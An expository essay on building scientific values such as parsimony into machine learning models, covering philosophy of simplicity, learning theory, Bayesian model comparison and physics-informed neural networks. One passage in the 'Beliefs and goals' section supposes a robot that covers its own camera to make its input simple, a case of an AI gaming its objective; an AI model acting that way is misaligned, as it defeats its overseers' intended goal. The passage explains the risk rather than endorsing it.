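# Encoding scientific values such as parsimony in machine learning models

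## Scientific values and the ways to put them into a model

Besides fit to the data, scientists prefer theories that are simple, cover a wide range of cases and agree with the physics they already trust. Philosophers call these features epistemic values, because scientists prize them for the sake of knowledge. Machine learning models now make many predictions that once required a theory, but a model can fit the data well without having any of these features. Encoding a scientific value in a model means choosing its design, training or data so that it tends to learn a pattern with that feature, out of the many that fit the evidence.

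A model can predict the positions of planets almost perfectly without containing a law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated orbits with Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in new orbits. But when they trained the network further to output gravitational forces, its answers implied a different, nonsensical formula for gravity in each sample of solar systems. Like Kepler's ellipses, the network predicted orbits well without explaining them. A small design choice can change what a transformer learns. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that a transformer with access to 100 past positions encodes the dimensions of an ellipse, whereas one with access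 to only two encodes the force almost exactly, though it predicts less accurately over long runs.

### What scientists want from a theory

The classic list of epistemic values comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, a lecture of 1973, named five:

- Accuracy: the theory's consequences agree with existing experiments and observations.
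- Consistency: the theory contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories about related matters.
- Scope: its consequences reach far beyond the observations it was meant to explain.
- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look isolated and confused.
- Fruitfulness: it discloses new phenomena, or unnoticed relationships among known ones.

Kuhn did not think the list settles disputes, because each value is imprecise and the values conflict. When astronomers compared Copernicus's sun-centred system with Ptolemy's earth-centred one, accuracy did not favour Copernicus until Kepler revised the system, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because a motionless earth was part of the physics that explained falling stones and water pumps. Simplicity favoured Copernicus only on one measure. Computing a planet's position took about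 the same work in both systems, but to explain the rough pattern of the motions, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two. An engineer told to "make the model prefer simplicity" therefore still has to decide which kind of simplicity to measure.

"Parsimony" has at least three meanings. It can mean that a theory posits few kinds of entity, or that its principles are few and concise, which in practice means short formulas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* calls the first "parsimony" and the second "elegance", while noting that many writers treat parsimony and simplicity as synonyms. More loosely, parsimony, or Occam's razor, is the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, under some stated measure of simplicity. Few entities and short formulas often conflict. For example, astronomers posited Neptune, a planet no one had yet observed,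 to keep the laws of celestial mechanics simple.

Physical simplicity is another kind, consisting of the regularities physicists expect of laws: symmetry, conservation, locality, smoothness and few free constants. An ellipse has a short formula, but predicting a planet's path by fitting an ellipse requires a long stretch of past positions. Predicting it with Newton's law requires only the present position and the one before, provided the time steps are small, so only the second method is local in time. These regularities also need to be treated separately from one another. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Structure Enters a World Model* that a planet's angular momentum (a measure of its motion around the star) stays constant along the orbit but changes sign in a mirror image, so a conserved quantity need not be unchanged by a symmetry.

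Whether such values are worth encoding depends on the field. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who said physicists "demand simplicity and rigidity" in their principles, and the biologist Francis Crick, who thought Occam's razor useful in physics but "very dangerous" in biology. The philosopher Elliott Sober offers a way to make sense of this disagreement. In *Ockham's Razor*, Sober (2026) treats the razor as a family of different uses and argues that when it is used to infer common causes, its justification usually rests on empirical assumptions. If this also holds for its other uses, a researcher who encodes simplicity is making an assumption about the subject matter that could be wrong.

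### How a model learns, and why data never settle what it learns

A machine learning model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss function combines the model's errors into one number, such as the average squared distance between predicted and true positions. Training changes the parameters step by step to reduce this number. The architecture is the part of the design that training does not change. It determines which computations take place, in what order, and which inputs each can use. The limit of two past positions in the experiment by Liu and colleagues was an architectural choice.

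Developers often train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a large body of data, commonly by predicting hidden or future parts of it. Such training is called self-supervised because nobody has to label the examples. In fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a smaller dataset adapts the model to a particular task. A foundation model is a large pretrained model meant to be adapted to many tasks. Vafa and colleagues pretrained on positions and fine-tuned on forces.

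A low loss shows that the function is nearly right on the training examples, but not what the function does elsewhere. This is the machine learning version of an old philosophical problem, the underdetermination of theory by data. Sixteenth-century astronomers knew, for example, that a planet moving on a circle whose centre lies away from the earth can have exactly the same observable motion as one moving on a small circle carried around a larger one. Norton recounts in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* how Copernicus's publisher Osiander used this example to argue that astronomical hypotheses need not be true, or even probable, to be useful for calculation.

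*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Each of the sixteen unobserved inputs could have any of nineteen outputs, so 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the data. For any unobserved input, such as 0, exactly one nineteenth of these functions return each possible output. A learner that gave them all equal weight would therefore have learned nothing about the unobserved inputs.

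Most people answer 0 because they have guessed the function x. But the function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with the result reduced to its remainder on division by 19, fits the three observations just as well and returns 9. The function x does belong to a small family, the 361 straight lines available in this setting, and according to standard learning theory a fit from a small family is less likely to be an accident. That is correct, but it gives no reason to choose the straight lines, because one can write down another family of 361 functions that contains the cubic. The second family looks rigged because the reader already prefers straight lines; as Ebtekar and colleagues point out, nothing in the three observations makes it so.

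The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this counting argument. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum et al., 2023) discusses a version in which every learner's accuracy on unseen examples is exactly 50% when averaged over all possible yes-or-no classification problems, so a learner that does better than chance on some problems must do worse on others. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over another that fits the training data equally well. In statistics, this bias often takes the form of a prior, the weight a learner gives each hypothesis before it sees data. How well the learner does depends on the match between its bias and the functions that actually occur. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) expresses this relation as an inner product between two vectors, each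 with one entry for every possible target function.

Goldblum and colleagues argue that learning can work despite the theorem, because real problems are not a random draw from all possible ones. They share a great deal of structure, and neural networks have biases that suit it. This is a good argument, but learning still needs a bias, and past success cannot supply the first one. Ebtekar and colleagues show that inferring a good bias from earlier problems is itself a learning problem, to which the same counting argument applies. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, reaches a similar conclusion from scientific practice. Theoretical assumptions enter when researchers formulate the problem, collect data, and design, train and evaluate the model. Researchers who suppress those assumptions in the hope of relying on the data alone tend to mistake statistical artefacts for discoveries.

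### Five places where a value can enter

Since some bias is unavoidable, researchers may as well choose it. They can put a scientific value into a model in five ways. The important difference is whether these enforce the value, so that the model cannot violate it, or only encourage it.

**A penalty in the loss.** The researcher adds a term that grows as the model departs from the desired feature:

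total loss = error on the data + λ × penalty

The number λ sets how much weight training gives to the penalty relative to the fit. A physics-informed neural network, for instance, is penalized during training for violating a known differential equation. The penalty only encourages the model to obey the equation, so training can accept a violation in return for a better fit, and nothing stops the trained model from violating the law on new inputs. Christou and colleagues trained some of their planetary models to output angular momentum as well as position, but the models don't use the angular momentum output when generating an orbit, so any benefit has to come from how training changed the rest of the network.

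A **constraint in the architecture** makes the value hold for every setting of the parameters. The usual example is equivariance, which means that transforming the input, say by rotating it, transforms the output in the corresponding way. Christou and colleagues gave one of their models a component that proposes each body's next displacement. It computes weights from distances and relative motions, which rotation leaves unchanged, and applies those weights to arrows between the bodies, which rotate with the system. The proposal therefore rotates too, whatever the component has learned. But the surrounding network rounds positions to a fixed grid and processes the bodies in a fixed order, so the guarantee does not extend to the final forecast. An architecture enforces only what it constrains, so a window of two positions enforces locality in time but merely encourages the network to represent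 force.

The drawback of enforcing a value is that no amount of data can correct it where it is wrong. For example, a model that must conserve mechanical energy cannot describe a pendulum that slows through friction. Ebtekar and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that building our ideas of how we think into AI systems fails in the long run, and they add that image recognition has since moved to networks with even less built-in structure. This evidence comes from fields with enormous datasets, so it is weaker for sciences in which each measurement is expensive.

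**A language for hypotheses.** Symbolic regression searches among formulas built from permitted symbols for a short one that fits the data, instead of adjusting a large network. Miles Cranmer, a Cambridge researcher who develops the symbolic regression software PySR, described it in a Quanta Magazine interview, *The Physicist Working to Build Science-Literate AI*, as a way of biasing a model towards the ideas from which people have constructed physics. Every answer is a formula in the allowed symbols, but it may not make physical sense. For example, one of the "laws" that Vafa and colleagues extracted from their transformer is short, but no physicist would call it simple, because it makes force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is a mass.

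**The network's own default bias.** Neural networks tend to learn simple functions even without an explicit incentive, which researchers call simplicity bias. This bias requires no extra work from the designer, but it only encourages simplicity and doesn't guarantee it. The designer also has limited control over which kind of simplicity it favours, and the planetary transformers show that a network can generalise well on its training task without learning anything a physicist would recognise.

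**The training data.** Cranmer contrasts giving a model the symbols of science with giving it a library of examples. He and colleagues in the Polymathic AI initiative released large collections of physics simulations and astronomical observations to pretrain models that will "bake in a sense of what is physically reasonable". This method also encourages reasonable answers without guaranteeing them. Asked whether such models would still make up false answers, Cranmer said that pretraining greatly reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

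The five ways of encoding a value overlap in practice, and a single project may use several. A researcher who wants to guarantee that a model conforms to a value has to build that value into the architecture or the hypothesis language, and has to be confident that it suits the domain. With the other three, evidence can override the value.

### Beliefs and goals

The phrase "putting values into a machine" is better known in connection with the value alignment problem, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell was already describing in a 2015 interview. Boge, in *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, follows Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook in treating it as the requirement that the objectives people put into machine learning systems align with human values, chiefly moral ones. In the interview, Russell briefly described the problem as a system being extremely good at optimising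 a utility function that "isn't quite right". A utility function scores outcomes, and the system tries to make the score as high as possible, while a loss function is the same device with the sign reversed, so the system tries to make it as low as possible.

Boge notes that misalignment can come from the architecture or the data as well as from a badly chosen loss. An architecture may make the intended objective unreachable, and a model may learn the biases in its data, as happened with COMPAS, software for predicting reoffending that acquired racial biases from past court decisions. Encoding scientific values can therefore go wrong at some of the same points as encoding human values. Boge uses this parallel to define an epistemic alignment problem, which is the problem of matching a model's objective to the epistemic aim of the research.

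The parallel can mislead, because an inductive bias makes a system favour certain conclusions about the world, while a goal affects what the system tries to bring about. For example, two space probes can use the same equations of gravity while one steers towards a moon and the other avoids it.

Norton makes a related distinction when he objects to the term "epistemic values". Simplicity and explanatory power, he argues, are means of getting closer to the truth, whereas values are ends that people esteem in their own right. The world determines which means succeed, but people can hold conflicting values without being mistaken about the facts. Norton is criticising Kuhn and the philosophers who followed him, but the same distinction matters for machines. If a model's bias towards simple laws does not suit its domain, its predictions will eventually fail, at least if someone tests it in new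 conditions. But a system with the wrong goal can predict the results of its actions perfectly and still pursue results that nobody wants.

Simplicity can be either a bias or a goal. As a bias, it leads a model to explain its observations by a simple law. As a goal, it could lead a robot to cover its own camera, since a black image is very easy to describe. The loss function alone does not determine which one a system ends up with. Minimising prediction error on recorded orbits shapes only a network's forecasts. If the system instead chooses actions, and training scores it on their consequences, the same kind of formula shapes what it does to the world.

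## What simplicity means and why a learner should prefer it

A computer can prefer the simpler of two hypotheses only if its designer has specified how to measure simplicity. Machine learning theorists mostly use three measures: the length of a hypothesis when written out, the range of data a model could have fit, and the number of hypotheses the learner had to choose from. The measures are closely related, but each comes with a different argument for preferring simpler hypotheses.

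### Short descriptions

The description length of a hypothesis is the number of bits needed to write it down in a chosen language. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it in a general-purpose programming language. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a one-line loop prints it. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because there is no pattern to exploit, so the program has to contain the whole record.

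In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned this measure into a prior. A program of L bits gets the weight 2^(−L), which is the probability of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. To make a prediction, the learner discards the programs whose output contradicts the data and takes a weighted vote among the rest. In the earlier example, the unknown function returned 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. In an ordinary programming language, "return x" is much shorter than the cubic that fits equally well, so for the input 0 the answer 0 gets far more weight than the answer 9.

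Nobody can run this method exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Suppose a program could compute the complexity of any string. A programmer could then write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity above a billion bits. But the second program would be much shorter than a billion bits, so the string it printed would have a complexity below a billion bits, which is a contradiction. The Solomonoff prior has a similar problem, because the learner would have to run every program to find out which ones fit the data, but some never finish, and no general test identifies those. A file compressor gives an upper limit on a string's complexity, but there is no general way to check how close that limit is.

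The measure also depends on the language. A string's complexities in two general-purpose languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This difference hardly matters for a very long string, but it can easily change which of two short hypotheses counts as simpler. A language with a one-symbol command for the cubic would make 9 the favoured answer. Sterkenburg (2024) points out in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that for any hypothesis that is simple in one language, someone can design another language in which it is complex. Choosing the simplest language doesn't help, because ranking the languages by simplicity would require yet another language.

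### Models that could have fitted anything

Bayesian statistics favors simpler models even if we don't give complicated ones a lower prior. It compares models by their marginal likelihood, the probability a model gives to the observed data, averaged over all possible values of its parameters and weighted by the prior on those values.

Two models could describe a particular sequence of ten coin tosses. In the first, the coin is fair, so every sequence has probability 1/1024, or about 0.00098. In the second, the coin's probability of heads is unknown, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the tosses.

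| Heads in 10 tosses | Fair coin | Unknown bias, averaged | Unknown bias, best-fitting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.00098 | 0.00043 | 0.0012 |
| 7 | 0.00098 | 0.00076 | 0.0022 |
| 8 | 0.00098 | 0.0020 | 0.0067 |
| 9 | 0.00098 | 0.0091 | 0.039 |

When each model is judged by its best fit, the unknown bias scores higher in every row because it can be adjusted to the data. The result changes when the fit is averaged over the possible biases. With six heads, the fair coin then gives the sequence more than twice the probability that the unknown bias does, because the unknown-bias model puts much of its probability on sequences that are nearly all heads or nearly all tails. With eight heads the unknown bias gives the higher probability, and with nine it is higher by a factor of nine. The comparison can also be made in bits. An efficient code based on the fair-coin model uses 10 bits for the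 tosses, whatever the result. A code based on the unknown bias uses about 11.2 bits for the sequence with six heads and 6.8 for the one with nine.

In *It's all in your head*, Fowlie (2026) applies this method to an example from the statistician Harold Jeffreys. A quadratic law for a falling ball has two unknown numbers, the initial speed and the acceleration, and a cubic law adds a third. After four measurements, the quadratic law is ahead by a factor of about 120. Most of this comes from the third measurement, which contributes a factor of about 18. The first two measurements more or less determine the quadratic law's two numbers, so it predicts the third measurement sharply, while the cubic law still allows a wide range of outcomes.

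This advantage depends on the prior for the cubic term, which Fowlie gave a typical size of 50 metres per second cubed. That could be reasonable for a sheet of paper that flutters as it falls. If the term instead represents a slow drift in the strength of gravity, it must be tiny, and the factor of 120 disappears once the prior reflects this. The cubic law still has an extra parameter, but its predictions are no longer vaguer. Likewise, if the coin's unknown bias must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, its average for six heads rises to 0.00094, almost equal to the fair coin's. So the marginal likelihood penalises a model for spreading its predictions too widely, and a parameter adds to the penalty only if the prior lets it vary enough to widen them noticeably.

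Particle physicists have relied on a similar argument with much larger numbers. In a toy calculation, Fowlie compares two models of the mass of the Z boson, one of the particles that carry the weak nuclear force. The mass is an adjustable number in one model, while in the other it is what remains after two enormous quantities almost cancel. If the adjustable number has the same prior in both models, the observed mass favours the model without the cancellation by about 10³² to 1. Since the 1980s, physicists' dislike of such coincidences, known as naturalness, has led them to theories that typically predicted new particles within reach of the Large Hadron Collider or earlier machines, but experiments have not found them. This doesn't invalidate the calculation, since a marginal likelihood compares only the models that someone has written down. Fowlie also grants that a physicist could start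 with odds of 10³² to 1 in favour of the model with the cancellation. But even an enormous factor in favour of the simpler model doesn't mean that experiments will confirm it.

### Counting the hypotheses

Learning theory offers a guarantee in place of a prior. Suppose a learner classifies examples as yes or no. Its training error is the share it gets wrong among the n examples it has seen, and its true error is the share it would get wrong in the long run on new examples from the same source. If the learner picks a hypothesis that takes L bits to write down, then with probability at least 1 − d:

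true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2n)

The formula comes from counting hypotheses. For one hypothesis fixed in advance, the probability that the true error exceeds the training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²), by a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. But a learner chooses its hypothesis after seeing the data, so it might pick one that did well by luck. There are at most 2^L hypotheses of L bits, so the probability that any of them has a gap larger than ε is at most 2^L × e^(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to d and solving for ε gives the square root above.

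With 10,000 examples, there is at least a 95% probability that a 100-bit hypothesis has a true error at most 0.06 above its training error. For a 10,000-bit hypothesis, the margin is 0.59, which is useless because tossing a coin achieves an error of 0.5. Reducing that margin to 0.06 would take about 960,000 examples.

Short hypotheses have an advantage in this derivation only because there can never be very many of them. The derivation doesn't show that they are more likely to be true, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl pointed out in 1978. A list of 2^100 extremely long hypotheses, drawn up before seeing the data, gets the same margin of 0.06. Sterkenburg adds that the philosopher Daniel Herrmann used this observation to build an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which selects from small sets of complex hypotheses and has a parallel guarantee.

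### Sterkenburg's argument for the razor

Sterkenburg therefore gives up on the simplicity of single hypotheses and defends a preference for simple classes of them. He measures a class's simplicity by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes if x is above some threshold" can label any single point yes or no, but no threshold makes the lower of two points a yes and the upper one a no, so the VC dimension is 1. The VC dimension doesn't always match the number of parameters. Rules based on the curve sin(αx) have only the parameter α, but their VC dimension is infinite, because a fast enough oscillation can produce any labelling of any number of suitably placed points.

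A class of hypotheses counts as learnable if some method, given enough examples, will probably find a hypothesis almost as good as the best in the class, whatever process generates the data. The central theorem of the field is that a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and that a lower dimension means the learner needs fewer examples.

Sterkenburg uses this theorem in a means-ends argument. A researcher has some prior knowledge about a problem and wants a method that works well if that knowledge is correct. The theorem guarantees such a method only for a class with finite VC dimension, and the guarantee gets stronger as the dimension falls. The researcher should therefore express the prior knowledge as the simplest class that it allows. The argument recommends simplicity as a means to reliable learning and does not assume that the world is simple.

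The justification holds only relative to the chosen class. Suppose an astronomer allows only circular orbits centred on the sun. The class is small, so a learner quickly finds the best circle. But planets move on ellipses, and no amount of data will remove the remaining error. In general, the total error is the error of the best hypothesis in the class plus the extra error of the hypothesis the learner picks, and simplicity reduces only the extra error. Sterkenburg accepts this. A class containing a single hypothesis is as simple as possible and leaves nothing to learn, so prior knowledge has to limit how simple the class is made. Structural risk minimisation automates part of the trade-off by considering a series of classes and weighing each one's complexity against its training error, but somebody still has to choose the series.

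A more important limit for science is that the guarantee applies only to new examples from the same source as the training data. The planetary transformer of Vafa and colleagues met that condition when it predicted new orbits, but the theorem doesn't imply that such a network has found the law of gravity, or that it would predict orbits accurately in a very different kind of solar system. The philosopher Kevin Kelly makes the related complaint that people use theories to decide how to act, and that their actions can change the conditions that produced the data. Sterkenburg treats this as an objection to the whole framework.

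Modern machine learning also raises doubt about whether the class has to be small at all. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, PNAS, 2025) illustrates this with curves fitted to data from a polynomial of degree three. A straight line fits badly and a polynomial of degree twenty swings wildly between the data points, as the classical theory suggests. But a polynomial of degree one thousand predicts well. Researchers call this pattern double descent because the prediction error falls, rises and then falls again as the number of parameters grows.

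Double descent weakens the advice to keep the class small, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives a guarantee for the worst case. A learner may do well without that guarantee. With a thousand coefficients and few data points, countless curves fit perfectly, and the fitting procedure happens to find a smooth one. The preference for simplicity then comes from the training algorithm rather than the class. Neural network training also has a measurable bias towards simple functions. Sterkenburg concedes that the standard theory seems unable to explain how deep networks generalise, and Dubova and colleagues regard it as an open question how well such oversized models work in entirely new settings.

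### Simplicity and the facts of the subject

The philosopher John Norton thinks it is a mistake to look for a general justification of simplicity. In *Simplicity as a Surrogate*, he argues that when an appeal to simplicity works, it stands in for facts about the subject that people don't bother to spell out. If a beach has a single line of bird tracks, left foot, right foot, left foot, the simplest explanation is one bird, and nobody seriously considers two one-legged birds hopping in step. Further along, hundreds of tracks criss-cross the sand. A rule to assume as few causes as possible would still favour one bird, but everyone infers a flock. People know that one-legged birds are rare and flocks are common, and this knowledge supports both conclusions.

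Norton's view explains why the choice of language caused so much trouble above. He argues that a preference for short descriptions is a good guide only if the language suits the facts. The quadratic law for a falling ball is short because physicists describe motion in terms of speed and acceleration, which are the quantities that matter when gravity is constant. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton extends this analysis to the Akaike information criterion, a popular statistical formula for choosing between models. In *The Facts of the Matter* (2005), a reply to an earlier essay by Norton, the philosopher Daniel Steel objected that facts cannot settle everything, because the main disputes about induction concern its proper standards and aims. The objection has some force for machine learning. An engineer may learn from facts about planets which laws to expect, but not whether the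 model should predict positions or explain them.

Norton exempts two uses of simplicity from his criticism. The first is deciding the order in which to try hypotheses. In 1929 Edwin Hubble proposed that galaxies recede at a speed proportional to their distance. A tenth-order polynomial would also have fitted, but if the straight line was wrong, new data would reveal it much sooner. Trying the simpler hypothesis first is therefore good advice even if complicated laws are as common as simple ones. The second use is pure summary. The Moody chart, for example, condenses many experiments on the flow of fluids through pipes, and any compact formula that reproduces the results will do as a summary. But engineers who use the chart to design a new pipe assume that it includes every variable that matters and that its curves are right between the measured points. Data compression likewise needs no assumptions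 about the world until someone uses the compressed description to make predictions.

Protein folding is a case where the facts don't favour short laws. Newton derived the orbits of the planets and the rhythm of the tides from three laws of motion and one of gravitation. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, learned from a vast dataset and contains no comparable set of laws. Winsberg, in *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor*, attributes the difference to scale. An astronomer can ignore a planet's individual atoms because their details barely affect its orbit. In a protein, the interactions of individual atoms, hydrogen bonds and the surrounding fluid all operate at roughly the same scale and all affect the final shape.

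Winsberg concludes that nobody should expect simple theories to work for the whole of reality. That is persuasive, but AlphaFold still needs an inductive bias, as every learner does, even though it has no bias towards a few short equations. Winsberg's explanation is also the kind of fact that Norton has in mind. Simple laws are likely to work when small-scale details have little effect at larger scales, and a researcher can often find out whether this is the case.

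Dubova and colleagues review how well preferring simple models has worked across the sciences. In predicting whether offenders will reoffend, or how the lives of disadvantaged families will develop, they find little evidence that complex models beat simple ones that use a few important variables. In other cases simplicity causes errors. Simple models of brain activity can show oscillations when the activity is only changing slowly in space and time. Lego sets for older children can appear to cost more, less or the same, depending on whether the analysis includes the number and weight of the pieces. In a simulation by Dubova and others, artificial scientists who chose experiments at random learned better models than those who chose them using their current, faulty theories. Dubova and colleagues infer that deliberately simplified models could mislead real experimenters in the same way. This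 is plausible, but the simulation tested faulty theories, and not every simple theory is faulty.

### Keeping more than one hypothesis

Even when a simple hypothesis is a reasonable guess, someone who has to act on it may do better to consider the alternatives too. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) criticise Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known definition of machine intelligence, which scores an agent by its average performance over all possible environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Dominitz and Manski object that "simplicity" is vague and that they know of no serious reason to think simpler environments or hypotheses are more likely to be true. They also ask why a scientist should settle on one hypothesis instead of reporting what each plausible one predicts.

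Their main concern is missing data. In a large American household survey, more than 40% of people do not report their income. If exactly 40% give no answer, and half of those who do answer earn above some amount, the share of everyone surveyed who earn above it could be anything from 30% to 70%. The simplest assumption is that people who don't answer resemble those who do, which gives 50%. A larger survey with the same response rate would not make that assumption any more credible. A government whose policy works at 50% but fails at 65% would want to know the whole range.

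This criticism is most damaging to versions of the razor that select the simplest hypothesis and discard the rest. Solomonoff's method avoids the complaint about settling on one hypothesis because it keeps every hypothesis that fits, but it weights them in a way that Dominitz and Manski consider unfounded. They are less critical of Sterkenburg, whose argument does not depend on the truth being simple. They also accept that simplicity can be a clear and relevant notion when it concerns how much computation an algorithm needs. Climate scientists already follow Dominitz and Manski's recommendation, at least in part. They combine the forecasts of dozens of models from different research groups without selecting one, as Dubova and colleagues describe.

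### What an engineer has to choose

An engineer who wants a model to favor simple laws has to decide what counts as simple. Dubova and colleagues distinguish parsimony by components, which means having few variables, causes or mechanisms, from parsimony by constraints, which means being able to fit few patterns of data. A model can have one without the other. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, has many components but makes such precise predictions that very few results other than those observed would fit it. A formula with a single parameter, on the other hand, can trace almost any shape, including the outline of an elephant. Removing components may make a model easier to understand, but it reduces the model's freedom to fit noise only if it also tightens the constraints.

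The engineer must also choose a language or a prior. In a language where a cosine adds no more to a formula's length than a plus sign, a penalty on length would hardly discourage the cosine of a cosine that Vafa and colleagues extracted from their transformer. A physicist who finds that formula absurd knows something about forces that the symbol count leaves out, and the engineer has to weight the symbols to reflect that knowledge.

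Then there is the exchange rate between simplicity and fit, the number λ in a penalised loss. Suppose a law predicts measurements whose random errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Apart from a constant, the number of bits needed to record both the law and the measurements is:

total bits = description length of the law + (sum of squared errors) / (2σ² ln 2)

Multiplying by 2σ² ln 2 turns this into the sum of squared errors plus λ times the description length, with λ equal to about 1.39σ². If an extra coefficient takes 10 bits, it is worth including only if it lowers the sum of squared errors by more than 13.9σ². An engineer who believes σ is twice as large should require four times that reduction. Choosing λ therefore means assuming how noisy the measurements are, and a bad choice makes the model fit noise or leave out real structure.

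Finally, the engineer can choose when to apply the preference. Scientists traditionally start with a simple model and add to it when the data require it. Dubova and colleagues describe the opposite order, in which researchers first fit a flexible model to the data and then compress it into a simpler one. In work they cite, the compressed models were as accurate as the complex originals, while simple models trained directly on the data captured less of the structure. In one case, psychologists fitted a complex model to about 40 million moral decisions and used it to refine simpler theories of moral judgment. Starting with a flexible model makes most sense when the researcher expects a simple law but does not yet know which variables belong in it.

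## Physical laws as penalties in the training loss

The loss of a physics-informed neural network (PINN) penalizes violations of a known differential equation, which relates a quantity to its rates of change. Researchers used neural networks to solve such equations in the 1990s, but the current method and its name come from *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)* by Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017). The journal version, *Physics-informed neural networks*, followed in 2019.

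PINNs have two main uses. In the forward use, the researcher knows the whole equation and wants its solution. In the inverse use, the researcher knows the form of the equation but not its constants, and estimates them from measurements.

### Solving a known equation

The first example in Part I is Burgers' equation, a simplified model of a fluid moving in one dimension:

u_t + u·u_x − (0.01/π)·u_xx = 0

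Here u is the fluid's velocity at time t and position x. The term u_t is its rate of change over time, u_x is its slope in space, and u_xx is the rate at which that slope changes. The velocity starts as a smooth wave and stays at zero at both ends. By about t = 0.4 the wave has steepened into an almost vertical front, which ordinary numerical methods find hard to resolve. The method has five steps:

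1. A small network, with 3,021 parameters, takes t and x as inputs and outputs an estimate of u.
2. Software computes the exact derivatives of that output with respect to t and x. It does this by automatic differentiation, the same technique that tells a training algorithm how the loss depends on each parameter.
3. The software puts these derivatives into the left side of the equation. The result, called the residual, is zero wherever the network satisfies the equation. Raissi and his co-authors computed it at 10,000 scattered points, without needing to know the true velocity at any of them.
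4. At 100 other points, on the starting wave and at the two ends, the software compares the output with the known velocity.
5. Training reduces the average squared residual plus the average squared error at the 100 known points.

Later versions usually give each part its own weight:

total loss = λ₁ × (residual) + λ₂ × (error at the start and the boundaries) + λ₃ × (error on any measurements)

The original version had no adjustable weights. After about a minute of training on one graphics card, the network's relative error (the size of the error divided by the size of the solution) was 0.067%. But the accuracy varied erratically with the number of points at which the software checked the equation. The error was 6.6% with 2,000 points, 27% with 4,000, and 0.068% with 7,000. Raissi and colleagues acknowledged that training isn't guaranteed to find the best solution, and they warned against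 treating PINNs as replacements for classical solvers.

The number of points needed is also a problem, because the loss measures the residual only at those points. A grid with 100 points along each axis has 10,000 points in two dimensions and a trillion in six.

### Trading the law against the facts

A much simpler equation shows what the weights do. Suppose u' = −u and u(0) = 1, so u starts at 1 and shrinks at a rate equal to its current size. The solution is e^(−t), which falls to 0.368 at t = 1. The residual is u' + u.

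The function u = 0 satisfies the law, with a residual of zero everywhere, but it starts at 0 instead of 1. The function 0.5e^(−t) also satisfies the law but starts at 0.5. Identifying the right solution therefore requires the starting value as well. If the starting value has a weight of 1 and the residual has a weight of λ, the loss for u = 0 is 1, however large λ is.

The true solution has a loss of zero for any choice of weights. A perfectly flexible network with a perfect training algorithm would therefore always find it. The weights matter because real networks only approximate the solution and real training stops early. To see the effect in an extreme case, suppose the model can produce only straight lines, a + bt, for times between 0 and 1. For a given starting value a, the slope with the smallest average squared residual is −9a/14, and the residual term that remains is a²/28. The total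 loss is then:

λa²/28 + (a − 1)²

This is smallest when a = 28/(28 + λ), which gives the following lines:

| Weight on the law (λ) | Value at t = 0 | Value at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.966 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.737 | 0.263 |
| 100 | 0.219 | 0.078 |
| 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.010 |
| True solution | 1 | 0.368 |

The only straight line that satisfies the law exactly is u = 0, so a heavy weight on the law pushes the model towards zero. With no weight on the law, the line starts at 1 but can have any slope. A neural network can follow e^(−t) closely, so this equation is easy for it. But the same trade-off appears when a solution is hard to represent or hard to find.

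In the statistical reading of a penalised loss, the weight on a law depends on how accurate the law is compared with the measurements. If measurements are typically wrong by σ and the law is typically off by s, the weight should be σ²/s² when the loss sums squared errors instead of averaging them. This weight becomes infinite for an exact law, so a researcher who is certain of a law should, on this reading, give it a very large weight. However, the table shows how such a weight affects a model that cannot satisfy the law exactly.

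The researcher can avoid this problem by building the starting value into the model as a hard constraint. If the network's output is N(t), defining u(t) = 1 + t·N(t) ensures that u equals 1 at t = 0 whatever the network computes. The model can then no longer represent u = 0, and the loss has no other term to trade off against the penalty for breaking the law, so the best straight line runs from 1 to 0.357 for every positive λ.

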